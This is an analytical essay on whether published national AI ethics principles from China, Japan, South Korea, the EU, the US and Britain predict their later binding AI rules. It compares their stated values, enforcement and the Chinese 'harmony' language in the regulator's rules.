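# Do culturally framed national AI principles predict actual safety regulation?

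## What are national AI principles, and what would it mean for them to predict regulation?

National AI principles are published statements of the values that a government wants people to respect when they build or use artificial intelligence. China, Japan, South Korea, the European Union, the United States and Britain have all issued them, mostly since 2019. Nearly all include transparency, fairness, safety and accountability. Other values are more local, such as harmony in China, human-centredness in Japan or fundamental rights in Europe.

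Over the same years, these governments have also written binding rules that affect AI, some much stricter than others. *Navigating AI Policy Landscapes* (2025), a comparison of the United States, Europe, China and Singapore, links Europe's rules to a culture that values democratic governance and personal freedom, and the lighter American approach to an ethos of entrepreneurship. If that reading is right, someone who read only the 2019 principles could have guessed roughly which laws would follow. Testing this requires defining "principles", "law" and "strict", because each can mean several different things.

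### What a principles document is, and who writes it

In the most recent example, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT announced principles on 24 August 2026 with three core values (human dignity, the common good and the sustainability of humanity) and seven guidelines, including privacy protection, accountability and transparency. Under the heading of human-centredness, the text encourages developers to define an AI system's role clearly and to let a person intervene when necessary. *Korea's AI ethics principles lack binding force, specificity* (The Korea Times, 2026) quotes Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, as saying "there are no sanctions for not following them." An industry official quoted in the article expected little practical effect because companies have to do most of these things anyway.

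Different kinds of bodies write these principles. In Korea, the ministry works with a state research institute. The two also produced an earlier set of guidelines in 2020, which Jo, in *Ministry of Science and ICT Unveils 'Human-Centered' National AI Ethics Guidelines*, described as standards for voluntary compliance. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed 52 experts from universities, industry and civil society to write its guidelines. Japan's principles came from an expert group at the Cabinet Office, which asked for public comments before publishing them. Larsson (2020), in *On the Governance of Artificial Intelligence through Ethics Guidelines*, describes both groups and finds that European-style guidelines state values firmly but seldom explain who should do what to put them into practice. An expert group under China's Ministry of Science and Technology wrote the principles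 that appear in English in DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019). Britain's government wrote its own in a 2023 white paper, which asks existing regulators to apply five principles within their current powers.

Advisory groups cannot legislate, so the people who choose which values the principles name are often not the people who later draft legal duties. Governments can also endorse principles weakly. The G20 (2019), the forum of large economies, "supports" one section of its AI principles but only "takes note" of the recommendations in the next.

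Lawyers call documents of this kind soft law, meaning guidance, standards and codes that people can ignore without punishment. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) cites a count by Gutierrez and Marchant, who found 634 soft-law programmes for AI, about 95 percent of them published between 2015 and 2019. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer, praises soft law as flexible, adaptable and quick to implement, and counts codes of conduct and certification seals as forms of it.

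### Statutes, regulations and standards

A binding rule is a law or regulation that creates a duty and gives an authority some power to act on a breach. A legislature passes a statute. A ministry or agency then often fills in the details through a regulation, which draws its force from the statute; Korea's AI Basic Act, for example, has an Enforcement Decree. (The EU uses the word differently. An EU "regulation", such as the AI Act of 2024, is itself a full law that applies directly in every member state.)

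A technical standard specifies how to build, measure or document something. Standards bodies write these standards, which are voluntary until a law attaches some consequence to them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes how the EU's AI Act does this. A company that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has published in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to comply with the Act. A company that follows the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (models that can do many different tasks) may cite the code as evidence of compliance but gets no such presumption. At the end of July 2026 no harmonised standard for general-purpose models existed, so the code, the most detailed safety text in Europe, bound only the companies that had signed it.

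A document's level of detail is therefore a poor guide to whether it is legally binding. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, warn that voluntary guidance can describe a practice more fully than legislation does and yet carry no penalty. Schwab and colleagues found the same pattern in their sample, which covers the EU, Japan, Korea and Britain but not China or the United States. Fifteen of the twenty binding instruments relevant to general-purpose AI never define the term, while nearly half of the non-binding ones do.

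Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 is a borderline case of a binding rule. The government can request information from companies, issue guidance and disclose noncompliance, but it cannot impose fines. Prabhakar and colleagues use the Act to show that a country can have a statute without coercive enforcement. Schwab and colleagues record no hard law for Japan in the areas they mapped. Both descriptions are fair, and a ranking of countries by "strictness" would differ depending on which one the analyst used.

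### The order of events

The first documents came from researchers and professional societies. SPRi, a Korean software-policy institute, lists the Asilomar AI Principles and the ethical guideline of Japan's AI society, both from 2017. Government texts cluster in the spring of 2019; a paper by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications dates the EU group's guidelines to 8 April 2019. Binding rules came later and are still changing. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and banned systems that generate non-consensual intimate images. Jiji Press reports in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) that a Japanese government panel has outlined a bill that would add penalties to the 2025 Act. For Korea, the OECD's policy database (2026) gives the dates of both the bill and the law.

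| Date | Document or law | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Asilomar AI Principles; guideline of Japan's AI society | SPRi |
| July 2017 | China's national AI development plan | Larsson |
| March 2019 | Japan's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI | Larsson |
| April 2019 | EU expert group's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI | Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications |
| June 2019 | G20 AI Principles; China's Governance Principles | G20; DigiChina |
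| February 2020 | EU white paper proposing rules for high-risk AI | Larsson |
| July 2020 | First version of Korea's AI bill | OECD |
| Late 2020 | Korea's first national AI ethics guidelines | Jo |
| 2022 | China's binding rules on synthetic media; US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (non-binding) | Prabhakar and colleagues |
| 2023 | China's generative AI measures; Britain's white paper; US Executive Order 14110 on AI safety | Prabhakar and colleagues |
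| August 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | Prabhakar and colleagues |
| December 2024 | Korea's parliament passes the AI Basic Act | OECD |
| January 2025 | US government revokes Order 14110 | Prabhakar and colleagues |
| June 2025 | Japan promulgates the AI Promotion Act, without fines | Prabhakar and colleagues |
| September 2025 | China's labelling rules for AI-generated content take effect | Prabhakar and colleagues |
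| January 2026 | Korea's AI Basic Act takes effect | Prabhakar and colleagues |
| July 2026 | EU Digital Omnibus enters into force | European Union |
| August 2026 | Korea's new AI ethics principles | The Korea Times |
| November 2026 | Japanese panel outlines penalties for the 2025 Act | Jiji Press |

### Three things a principle might predict

The weakest claim is that principles predict whether a government adopts binding rules. A stronger claim is that they predict what the rules cover, so a government that stresses privacy would regulate personal data and one that stresses social stability would regulate content. A third is that they predict enforcement and testing, meaning who can inspect a model, what happens after a breach and how large the penalty is.

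These outcomes diverge in practice. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped have provisions in at least three of four areas (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), yet only 22 percent of all provisions are in binding law. Almost none of the public bodies that evaluate models has the power to act on its findings. A study of these governments would therefore find broad agreement if it measured which areas their provisions cover, but wide differences if it measured how much legal force those provisions have.

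Shared values cannot explain those differences. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 initiatives that had issued statements of principle, and cited reviews that found them converging on much the same short list. If every country promises transparency, we can't use that promise to predict which of them will enforce it. Mittelstadt also suspected that this agreement hides real political disagreement, in which case the same word would lead to different rules in different countries. So if national principles do predict regulation, it must be through the values that differ between countries or through differences in what the shared words mean.

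Principles could also lead to either more regulation or less. When Korea's ministry presented a draft of its new principles in August 2026, its section chief Choi Woo-seok said that if people follow them properly "there will be no need for additional regulatory measures". In his view, principles can replace rules. Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads AI safety at the Korean internet company Kakao, feared instead that the draft's wording would influence legislators' later debates, because its transparency principle included disclosure of training data, which they had not settled. Both remarks appear in Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released* (2026). Anyone who claims that principles predict regulation has to say beforehand which effect they expect, because otherwise both a strict law and no law would count as confirmation.

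Principles can also predict regulation without influencing it. For example, a long tradition of constitutional rights could produce both rights-based principles and rights-based laws, even if neither influenced the other.

### Following a value word into the law

If a principles document influenced a later law, the law's text should show it. A researcher can check by following one word that names a value from the principles into the law's purpose clause, then to an operative duty, and finally to a sanction or a test.

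A purpose clause is the opening article of a law, which states the law's aims and creates no duty by itself. Korea's AI Basic Act has one in Article 1 and lists "basic principles" in Article 3 (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026, English text). An operative duty is a provision that requires or forbids specific conduct by a named party. Carry-through means that a stated value reappears as an operative duty backed by a test or a sanction.

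Suppose a hypothetical country's AI principles include respect for human dignity, and its AI law opens with the aim of protecting it. Article 20 requires any employer that screens job applicants with AI to have a person review each rejection. Article 40 lets an inspector demand records of those reviews and fine an employer that has none. The dignity principle is then reflected in an enforceable duty. If Article 40 were removed, employers could neglect that duty without penalty. If Article 20 were removed too, the law would contain only the stated aim of protecting dignity.

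An aspiration in a statute still has some legal weight. European laws begin with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the legislature's reasons. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that recitals do not bind on their own, but courts and authorities read the articles in light of them. A purpose clause can similarly influence how an ambiguous duty is interpreted. Value language can therefore matter, but only if there is an operative duty to interpret and a court or regulator is willing to use that language to interpret it.

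Anyone tracing a principle into law should look at the law's content as well as its vocabulary. A law that bans manipulation may protect dignity without using the word, and it deserves more credit than one that orders companies to "respect dignity" so vaguely that no inspector could establish a breach.

*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) compared the goals in national AI policies with the instruments meant to deliver them. It found that the most common mismatch involved ethical objectives, which often had no implementing instrument or only a vague one. Goals and instruments matched best in rights-based systems, mostly European ones, which gives some support to the view that stated principles predict regulation. However, the study measured consistency within policy documents, and an instrument named in a strategy may not become law.

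Even a completed trail leaves open whether the principle came first and whether it influenced the rule. Korea's AI bill reached parliament in July 2020, months before the ministry issued its first ethics guidelines. The 2026 principles also followed legislation, since the ministry made them under Article 27 of the AI Basic Act (Money Today, 2026). Coming first does not prove influence, however. According to Larsson, China's 2017 plan called for initial ethical norms by 2020 and their codification by 2025. The norms and rules were stages of one programme, so they would have appeared in the same order even if the drafters of the rules had never read the norms.

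Another question is whether the rule would be expected without the principles. Existing institutions are a strong rival explanation. Four in five of the governance bodies mapped by Schwab and colleagues have mandates older than general-purpose AI, and duties to report incidents mostly run through channels built for other purposes. A country with a powerful data-protection authority will probably regulate AI through data protection, whatever its principles on harmony or dignity. Soft law has clearly shaped binding text in some cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the AI Act took its definition of an AI system from the OECD's non-binding recommendation. However, this was a technical definition, which is much easier to copy than a value.

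### What a comparison of four countries can show

Most claims about culture and AI law rest on a handful of places, so chance alone can produce an apparent link between the two. For example, a researcher could rank China, Japan, Korea and the EU by some feature of their value language, and again by the strictness of their rules. Four places can be ranked in 24 different orders (4 × 3 × 2 × 1), so even if values and strictness were unrelated, the two rankings would match perfectly 1 time in 24, or about 4 percent of the time.

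That result is less impressive if the analyst had several ways to get it. An analyst can score strictness by whether binding rules exist, what they cover or how the state enforces them. If these three measures were independent, the chance that at least one matched the value ranking perfectly would be 1 − (23/24)³, or about 12 percent. The measures are related, which lowers the chance somewhat, but other choices by the analyst raise it. For example, the analyst might also accept a near miss, in which two adjacent places in the ranking are swapped. Four of the 24 possible orders would then qualify, about 17 percent, and the chance of at least one success with three independent measures would rise to 42 percent.

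Adding countries helps less than it seems to. Six jurisdictions can be ranked in 720 ways, so a perfect match would be very unlikely by chance, but ranking them would take many judgement calls. In August 2026, China had several binding instruments but no single AI statute, while the EU had a single statute but had just postponed a large part of it. Someone must decide which is stricter, and each such decision is another chance to arrive at the expected order. The countries also aren't independent cases, because their governments read one another's drafts and several of them agreed to the same G20 text.

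Change over time within one country is better evidence, because language, legal tradition and broad culture change slowly and so stay roughly fixed between two dates. In August 2026 Prabhakar and colleagues still described human-centred principles as the normative basis of Japanese policy, as they had been since 2019. Under those principles Japan passed a law without penalties, and eighteen months later a government panel proposed adding penalties and a requirement that providers of advanced AI take measures against cyberattacks. Jiji Press links the proposal to rapid advances in AI and a rise in attacks that exploit it. Principles that stayed the same cannot explain this change, though they may have influenced the form of the first law.

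The method's weakness is that other things change as well. Governments fall, and a new generation of models reaches every country in the same month. Comparing several values within a single document partly addresses this. If a country's principles include both privacy and dignity but only privacy makes it into law, national culture is a poor explanation for the difference, because it is the same for both values. Timing on narrow points also helps. Korea's ministry put training data disclosure into its draft principles in August 2026, while legislators had still not settled whether to require it of companies. If a statutory duty follows, it will be clear that the principle came first.

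## How different are the values that the documents state?

This section compares the values stated in eight texts. Governments, or expert bodies with government backing, published seven of them between March 2019 and March 2023. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, adopted the eighth in May 2019. The table separates each text's opening value from the rest because drafters can most easily show a national preference in what they put first.

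| Document | Opening value | Other main headings |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, Social Principles of Human-Centric AI (March 2019) | Human-centredness | Education, privacy, security, fair competition, fairness with accountability and transparency, innovation |
| EU expert group, Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (April 2019) | Respect for human autonomy | Prevention of harm, fairness, explicability |
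| OECD AI Principles (May 2019) | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, accountability |
| Beijing AI Principles (May 2019) | Doing good | Serving humanity, responsibility, risk control, inclusion, informed consent, harmony and cooperation |
| China, Governance Principles (June 2019) | Harmony and friendliness | Fairness, inclusivity, privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, agile governance |
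| Korea, AI ethics standards (December 2020) | Human dignity | Common good of society, fitness of technology for its purpose |
| US, Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights (October 2022) | Safe and effective systems | Protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, human alternatives |
| Britain, white paper principles (March 2023) | Safety, security and robustness | Transparency and explainability, fairness, accountability and governance, contestability and redress |

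The documents open with different values. Japan, Korea and the EU group begin with the individual person, while the OECD and the Beijing text begin with general welfare. The two latest texts, from the United States and Britain, begin with safety. Only one of the eight opens with harmony. The entries in the last column are much more alike, and few readers could match them to countries without the first column. All eight texts include transparency in some form, although the two Chinese ones place it under a broader heading.

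Headings can also be a poor guide to the law. Britain had kept the EU's data protection rules in its own law, but its five principles have no privacy heading. The American Blueprint has one, although the United States had no general federal privacy statute in 2022. Predicting privacy law from these headings would therefore have ranked the two countries in the wrong order.

The texts differ more in whom they address than in the values they state. The White House science office wrote the Blueprint's five principles as protections for an individual, with sentences that begin "You should". Britain wrote its five for regulators to apply. The EU group wrote for the organisations that develop, deploy and use AI, and turned its four principles into seven requirements, beginning with human agency and oversight. China's committee addressed everyone involved in AI development. Readers can infer something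 about the style of regulation the drafters had in mind from these choices, perhaps more than from the opening value.

### Harmony in two Chinese texts

People often confuse the two Chinese documents, which appeared 23 days apart. The *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* came out on 25 May 2019. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting, and Tsinghua and Peking universities endorsed the principles the same day. The second of the fifteen principles calls for respect for human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights. Harmony appears only near the end, under governance, where it concerns cooperation between disciplines, organisations and regions to avoid a "malicious AI race".

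The national expert committee's Governance Principles followed on 17 June and listed harmony first. In DigiChina's translation, the paragraph under that heading covers the common well-being of humanity, "human-machine harmony" and a ban on malicious uses. It also makes "safeguarding societal security and respecting human rights" a premise of AI development, a phrase that could be cited in support of either censorship or civil liberties.

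Danit Gal, a technology adviser who has compared East Asian approaches to AI, discussed both documents in an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation. The Beijing text refers to a philosophy of "optimising symbiosis". Zeng explained that this means harmony in the Chinese philosophical sense, with all forms of life evolving together rather than competing. Gal considered this approach to humans and machines distinctive, but found that most of the content of both documents matched international principles.

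Gal also described a third Chinese text from that spring, a draft pledge for the AI industry backed by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its tenth article proposed industry supervision and ethical reviews inside companies, which Gal saw as significantly stronger enforcement than was usual in AI ethics. The Chinese text that came closest to enforcement in 2019 therefore relied on corporate self-discipline, while the two that invoked harmony included less about who would check compliance.

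China appears close to Europe on dignity and autonomy in the Beijing principles, but less close in the June principles. The June text is the better guide to government policy because a national committee wrote it.

### What the content analyses counted

Several research groups have tried to measure how much such documents agree. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents from companies, governments, universities and other organizations. They grouped related words under eleven principles, so that "explainability" and "disclosure" both counted as transparency. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Dignity appeared in only 13 and solidarity in six. No principle appeared in all 84.

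This count could hardly have detected a distinctively Chinese value. The sample contained 20 documents from the United States and 14 from Britain, but only four from Japan, one from South Korea and none from China. The coding scheme also had no category for harmony. The nearest words were "cohesion", filed under solidarity, and "peace", under doing good.

Fjeld and colleagues (2020), in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, examined 36 influential documents and found eight common themes, which they thought might form the "normative core" of AI ethics. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) covered 200 documents from 37 countries and identified 17 principles. The five most common, as reported in Lab Manager's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus over the Ethical Use of AI*, were much the same as in 2019.

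| Value | Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | *Worldwide AI Ethics*, 200 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 87% | 82.5% |
| Justice and fairness | 81% | 75.5% |
| Avoiding harm, safety and security | 71% | 78% |
| Responsibility and accountability | 71% | 67% |
| Privacy | 56% | 68.5% |

The two studies defined their categories differently, so small differences between the columns mean little. The larger study also included only documents available in English, Portuguese, French, German or Spanish. It therefore covered Chinese, Japanese and Korean texts only in translation, and governments tend to translate the documents they want foreigners to read.

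The most direct count of differences between countries is in Tidjon and Khomh's *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (2022). They inspected more than 350 reports and websites and kept 100, dated 2016 to 2022, which yielded 100 sets of principles from 29 countries. They searched these for 33 keywords and found 521 occurrences, including 167 in American texts, 53 in British, 27 in Chinese, 25 in Japanese and 19 in Korean. Transparency was the most frequent principle in both Europe and Asia, followed by fairness in Europe and accountability in Asia.

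The totals mostly reflect who publishes a lot. The American figure includes the principles of the IEEE, an international engineering association with headquarters in the United States. Harmony was not among the 33 keywords, so this study could not have found it in Chinese documents either.

Keyword searches can also miss values because of translation. Tidjon and Khomh list security among China's principles but not safety. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both, which is why DigiChina translates it as "safe/secure". They do not list accountability either, although the sixth Governance Principle calls for an AI accountability mechanism. They also report that the OECD's principles leave out privacy. It has no heading of its own, but the text under "human-centred values" includes it.

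*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025), a more recent doctoral thesis, covers documents published between 2017 and 2024 by the EU, the United States, China and the IEEE. Du found that binding legislation made up 37.9 percent of the references to regulatory approaches in the Chinese material, and described three models: rights-based in Europe, market-driven in America and state-centred in China. These findings fit the cultural account but cannot test it, because Du coded laws, including the EU's AI Act, together with statements of principle. The data therefore already include the outcome that the principles are supposed to predict.

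### When the same word means different things

Mittelstadt suspected that the shared words hide disagreement. Fung and Etienne (2021) argue the same in *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* by comparing China's Governance Principles with the EU group's seven requirements. They trace the disagreement to people starting from different questions.

Fung and Etienne's clearest example is privacy. The European text protects a person's data from both companies and the state, while the Chinese text, as they read it, protects people from companies and criminals but leaves the state full access. They connect this with high public trust in the Chinese government and a Confucian tradition of deference to the heads of state and family. If they are right, two governments could both keep a promise of privacy as they understand it and still produce laws that differ on state access to data, the point that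 matters most to a European critic.

They see a similar split over fairness. The European guidelines concentrate on discrimination based on gender, ethnicity or disability, while the Chinese ones also aim to reduce gaps between regions, upgrade whole industries and prevent data monopolies. The contrast is real but weaker than this suggests, because the passage on regions and industries comes from China's third principle, on inclusivity. The second principle, on fairness, deals with bias and discrimination in data, algorithms and products, much as a European text would.

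Fung and Etienne also compare the form of the duties, describing the European text as setting conditions that AI must meet and the Chinese text as giving a direction in which it should improve. For example, the European text "requires processes to be transparent", while the Chinese text calls on developers to "continuously improve" transparency. They trace the European style to the Enlightenment and Europe's experience of totalitarianism, and the Chinese style to Confucian ideas of virtuous government.

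Part of this evidence depends on the translation. Fung and Etienne quote the Chinese text as saying that AI should eliminate prejudice and discrimination "as much as possible", and contrast this with the European "must be fair". DigiChina's translation has no such qualification and says developers should "eliminate bias and discrimination" by improving technology and management. The wording on transparency is equally soft in both translations, so the general observation still holds, but the contrast on fairness may come from the translator. The European text was also voluntary, even though it said "must".

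Jobin and colleagues found that meanings also vary widely for reasons other than national culture. To increase transparency, some documents recommended that companies disclose source code, while others recommended disclosing the limits of a system, the use of data or investments in AI. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations mostly proposed audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Companies also wrote about discrimination much less often than about fairness or bias. A Chinese ministry and a European expert group might therefore differ because they are different kinds of organisation with different powers. To attribute the difference to culture, a researcher would have to compare the same kind of author in each country.

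### From tool to partner

Gal (2019), in *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics*, compared the three East Asian countries in a different way, placing each on a scale from AI as a tool, which people own and command, to AI as a partner, with which they have something like a relationship. The chapter separately covers official policy, academic thought and local practice, and popular culture.

South Korea is near the tool end of the spectrum. *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics* (Heath 2020), a summary of Gal's chapter, describes a clear hierarchy of humans over machines in Korean policy. Guidelines from a Korean government agency in April 2018 assigned separate responsibilities to AI developers, providers and users, and called on developers to avoid systems with "antisocial" characteristics. Korean policy of this period already treated AI as a means to protect human dignity and promote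 the common good. Both aims became headline principles in 2020 and remain in the 2026 version, so in this case a government's language about values has stayed constant for years. Korean television dramas, meanwhile, often portray robots as friends, relatives and lovers.

In China, policy was also moving towards treating AI as a tool, while many researchers and users were moving away from that view. Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce had more than 660 million users, many of whom saw it as a friend or a love interest. Yi Zeng led the drafting of the Beijing principles, an endorsed public document, and also led a philosophical project called the Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles. The Harmonious principles go much further, proposing that AI should have privacy and that people should not be biased against machines. Neither idea appears in the Beijing principles, under which AI research is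 supposed to serve humanity.

Gal put Japan closest to the partner end because of its popular culture, robot-friendly media and religious ideas in which objects can have spirits. Some owners of Sony's robot dog Aibo have held religious rites for it when it broke down. Yet Japan's Social Principles warn against overdependence on AI and call for respect for human dignity, and Gal concluded that Japanese policy, too, was moving towards the tool end to align with international discussion.

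Gal's scale shows a gap within each country between popular attitudes and official documents, which is more useful for forecasting regulation than the cultural divide it is often cited for. Popular attitudes to robots differ widely between South Korea, China and Japan, but official documents in all three countries treat AI mainly as a tool. If culture doesn't carry over into the principles, it is unlikely to influence the law through them, though it could still do so by another route, such as voters or courts.

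### The evidence of overlap

All six jurisdictions belong to the G20, and Tidjon and Khomh note that the G20 drew its June 2019 principles from the OECD's five. China therefore supported "human-centred values and fairness" in the same month that its own expert committee put harmony first. Either Chinese officials consider the two phrases compatible, or at least one of the phrases didn't commit China to much.

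The six Gulf monarchies are far outside this group and have very different constitutions from Britain or Germany, but their national AI strategies name almost the same values. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (2025) found that all six strategies include privacy and data protection, five include accountability, five include transparency and four include fairness. Only two, those of the United Arab Emirates and Oman, include human-centred values.

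The Gulf study also measures how much a word helps to tell documents apart, using the natural logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain the word. A value found in all six strategies scores ln(6/6), which is zero, and human-centred values, found in two, score ln(6/2), or about 1.1. For the 84 documents that Jobin and colleagues collected, the same formula gives 0.14 for transparency, 1.87 for dignity and 2.64 for solidarity. Common values do little to distinguish documents, so a forecast has to rely on the less common ones.

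Even the rare values are seldom confined to one country. Korea's standards open with dignity, which the EU group also lists first among the fundamental rights underlying its guidelines. Dignity also appears in Japan's principles and in the Beijing text. Solidarity is one of the ten requirements under Korea's 2020 principles and is equally part of European social thought. Harmony is the only value in the eight texts that appears in just one country's documents, and the two documents that include it use it differently.

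Agreement of this kind may also commit governments to very little. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) points out that commercial organisations build most modern AI and may have little motive to act on voluntary frameworks that only set out what is right or good. A government that endorses transparency in such a document hasn't yet had to choose between a company's trade secrets and a citizen's right to an explanation. Throughout their sample, Jobin and colleagues found it unclear which principles should take priority, how to settle conflicts between them and who should enforce them, all of which a legislature has to decide.

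### What each set of values would predict

The table shows what someone who had read only the principles might expect of the laws. These expectations are based on the values each text opens with, whom it addresses, and the readings by Gal and by Fung and Etienne. "Strictness" means how far the law compels people, "subject" means what it covers, and "style" means how it works.

| Stated value | Strictness | Subject | Style |
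|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony as consensus (China) | Low | Industrial development, cooperation | Guidance, self-discipline, gradual improvement |
| Harmony as social order (China) | High | Disinformation and content that causes conflict | State supervision, removal of content |
| Human-centredness (Japan) | Low to medium | Overdependence, education, human control | Voluntary guidance, adapting society to AI |
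| Dignity and the common good (Korea) | Medium to high | Discrimination, automated decisions, antisocial design | Separate duties for developers, providers and users |
| Autonomy and fundamental rights (EU) | High | Specific harms to individuals, by companies or the state | Prohibitions, human oversight, ways to contest decisions |
| Individual protections (United States) | Medium to high | Unsafe systems, discrimination, privacy | Rights that a person can claim |
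| Safety and fairness, applied by regulators (Britain) | Low to medium | Risks within each sector | Existing regulators use their current powers |

The prediction in the European row is the riskiest, and so the most valuable. It would fail if the EU had passed a law with few prohibitions, or one that gave individuals no way to challenge a decision. The British row hardly counts as a prediction, because the same white paper contains both the values and the regulatory method. If Britain then follows that method, the government may simply be doing what it announced.

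The American row has the opposite weakness. The White House published the Blueprint as a non-binding document, and enacting most of its protections would have required Congress, which did not write it. Its title suggests strict law because a bill of rights normally binds the government and lets people go to court. A forecaster who relied on the wording would therefore expect strict rules, unlike one who considered which institution issued it.

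Human-centredness is also ambiguous. It could justify a legal requirement that a person approve every important decision, or it could equally mean that AI should make people's lives more convenient, in which case the government's main task is to help AI spread. Japan's vision of "Society 5.0", in which AI anticipates people's needs, is closer to the second reading, while the warnings about overdependence are closer to the first. Gal's scale doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because people who think of AI as a tool might regulate it like any other product, with safety standards and liability for the maker, or might see no need for special rules.

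Harmony is the hardest case because the two readings in the table predict opposite levels of strictness. Fung and Etienne defend both. They describe harmony as an ideal balance that people reach by restraining extreme passions to avoid conflict, and conclude that it "leaves little room for constraining rules". Later in the same paper, they explain that China outlaws disinformation and controls it more strictly than Europe does because false information creates discord, which a Confucian society does not tolerate. The theory would therefore be confirmed by either a lenient Chinese law or a strict one.

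Tying each reading of harmony to a particular area of regulation would make the theory testable. Fung and Etienne come close to this when they write that China was unlikely to regulate AI "with a broad brush" before it had caused serious harm in specific areas, but would act strictly where the effect on society was immediate. In that version, harmony predicts soft guidance for industry, strict rules for public content, and no early general statute. These predictions would be wrong if, for example, China's toughest rules concerned product safety or working conditions. Correct predictions would be less informative than wrong ones, because a one-party state has reasons to control public information whether or not its officials talk about harmony.

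It is also hard to explain the rules by the tradition behind the word. Fung and Etienne say that Confucian thought shaped government across East Asia, not only in China, but they observe that the Japanese trust their government less than many Europeans trust theirs. They also recount how Chinese reformers rejected Confucian values in the May Fourth Movement of 1919 and how later leaders revived the "harmonious society" as part of the national identity. Japan and Korea share much of that heritage but put human-centredness and dignity first. If the heritage determined the rules, the three countries should regulate AI in similar ways. If the choice of word matters more, it is more useful to study the officials who chose it and what they wanted from it than to study Confucian thought.

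## Did the language of harmony reach China's binding rules?

Harmony became less prominent in China's ethics documents within about two years. On 25 September 2021, the expert committee that had put it first in June 2019 published a longer text, the Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence, to implement its earlier principles in detail. Article 1 lists the aims as fairness, justice, harmony and security, according to the English version from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*). None of the six basic requirements in Article 3 has harmony as its heading, and "human-computer harmony and friendliness" is now one phrase under the first requirement, on human welfare. The Norms apply to everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI, but CSET notes that they include no means of enforcement or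 punishments.

### A different phrase in the binding rules

Binding rules on recommendation algorithms took effect five months later, on 1 March 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with three other departments. They cover systems that choose what people see online and systems that assign jobs to workers. The word "harmony" does not appear in the translation by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*. The purpose clause refers instead to core socialist values.

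The core socialist values are twelve values that the Chinese Communist Party announced in 2012. Four describe the nation (prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony), four describe society (freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law) and four describe the citizen (patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship). The rules refer to these values without listing them, so they include harmony only indirectly, as one of the twelve.

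The operative articles use different words again. Article 6 requires providers to "uphold mainstream value orientations", and Article 11 requires them to display information that fits those orientations on front pages, in popular search lists and in pop-up windows. Article 12 is the closest in substance to social harmony, but it only encourages providers to adjust rankings to "prevent or reduce controversies or disputes" and does not require them to.

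The regulation sets fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000) for providers that ignore duties such as telling users about the algorithm, letting them switch it off or registering it with the regulator. Breaches of Articles 6 and 11 do not carry these fines. Under Article 32, officials deal with them through whatever other laws apply, as they do with breaches of the duties to protect workers' pay and rest.

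Two more CAC rules took effect in 2023. The first, in January, covers deep synthesis, meaning technology that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. Its purpose clause again includes core socialist values, and Article 4 requires providers to keep to "the correct political direction", according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services*, 2022). The second, in August, covers generative AI services offered to the public. Its Article 4 made upholding core socialist values an operative duty for the first time, and the duty applies to anyone who provides or uses such a service (AGORA, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, 2023).

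| Text | Harmony | Core socialist values | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance Principles (2019) | First principle | Absent | None |
| Ethical Norms (2021) | Purpose clause and one phrase on human welfare | Absent from the general provisions | None |
| Recommendation algorithms (2022) | Absent | Purpose clause | Own fines for some duties, other laws for the rest |
| Deep synthesis (2023) | Absent | Purpose clause | Other laws |
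| Generative AI (2023) | Absent | Operative duty | Other laws; otherwise warnings, correction orders or suspension |
| AI ethics review (April 2026) | Purpose clause | Absent | Other laws |
| Human-like AI services (July 2026) | Absent | Operative duties on content and training data | Other laws; otherwise own fines or suspension |

Of the five binding texts in the table, one mentions harmony and others mention core socialist values, but none mentions both. The most likely reason is that different parts of the government are responsible for them. The harmony texts come from the science and industry ministries and their experts, while the CAC coordinates the others. The industry ministry also co-signed the rules on recommendation algorithms, so it has signed both kinds of text. National culture can't explain the difference, because both kinds come from the same government.

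### The ethics review measures of April 2026

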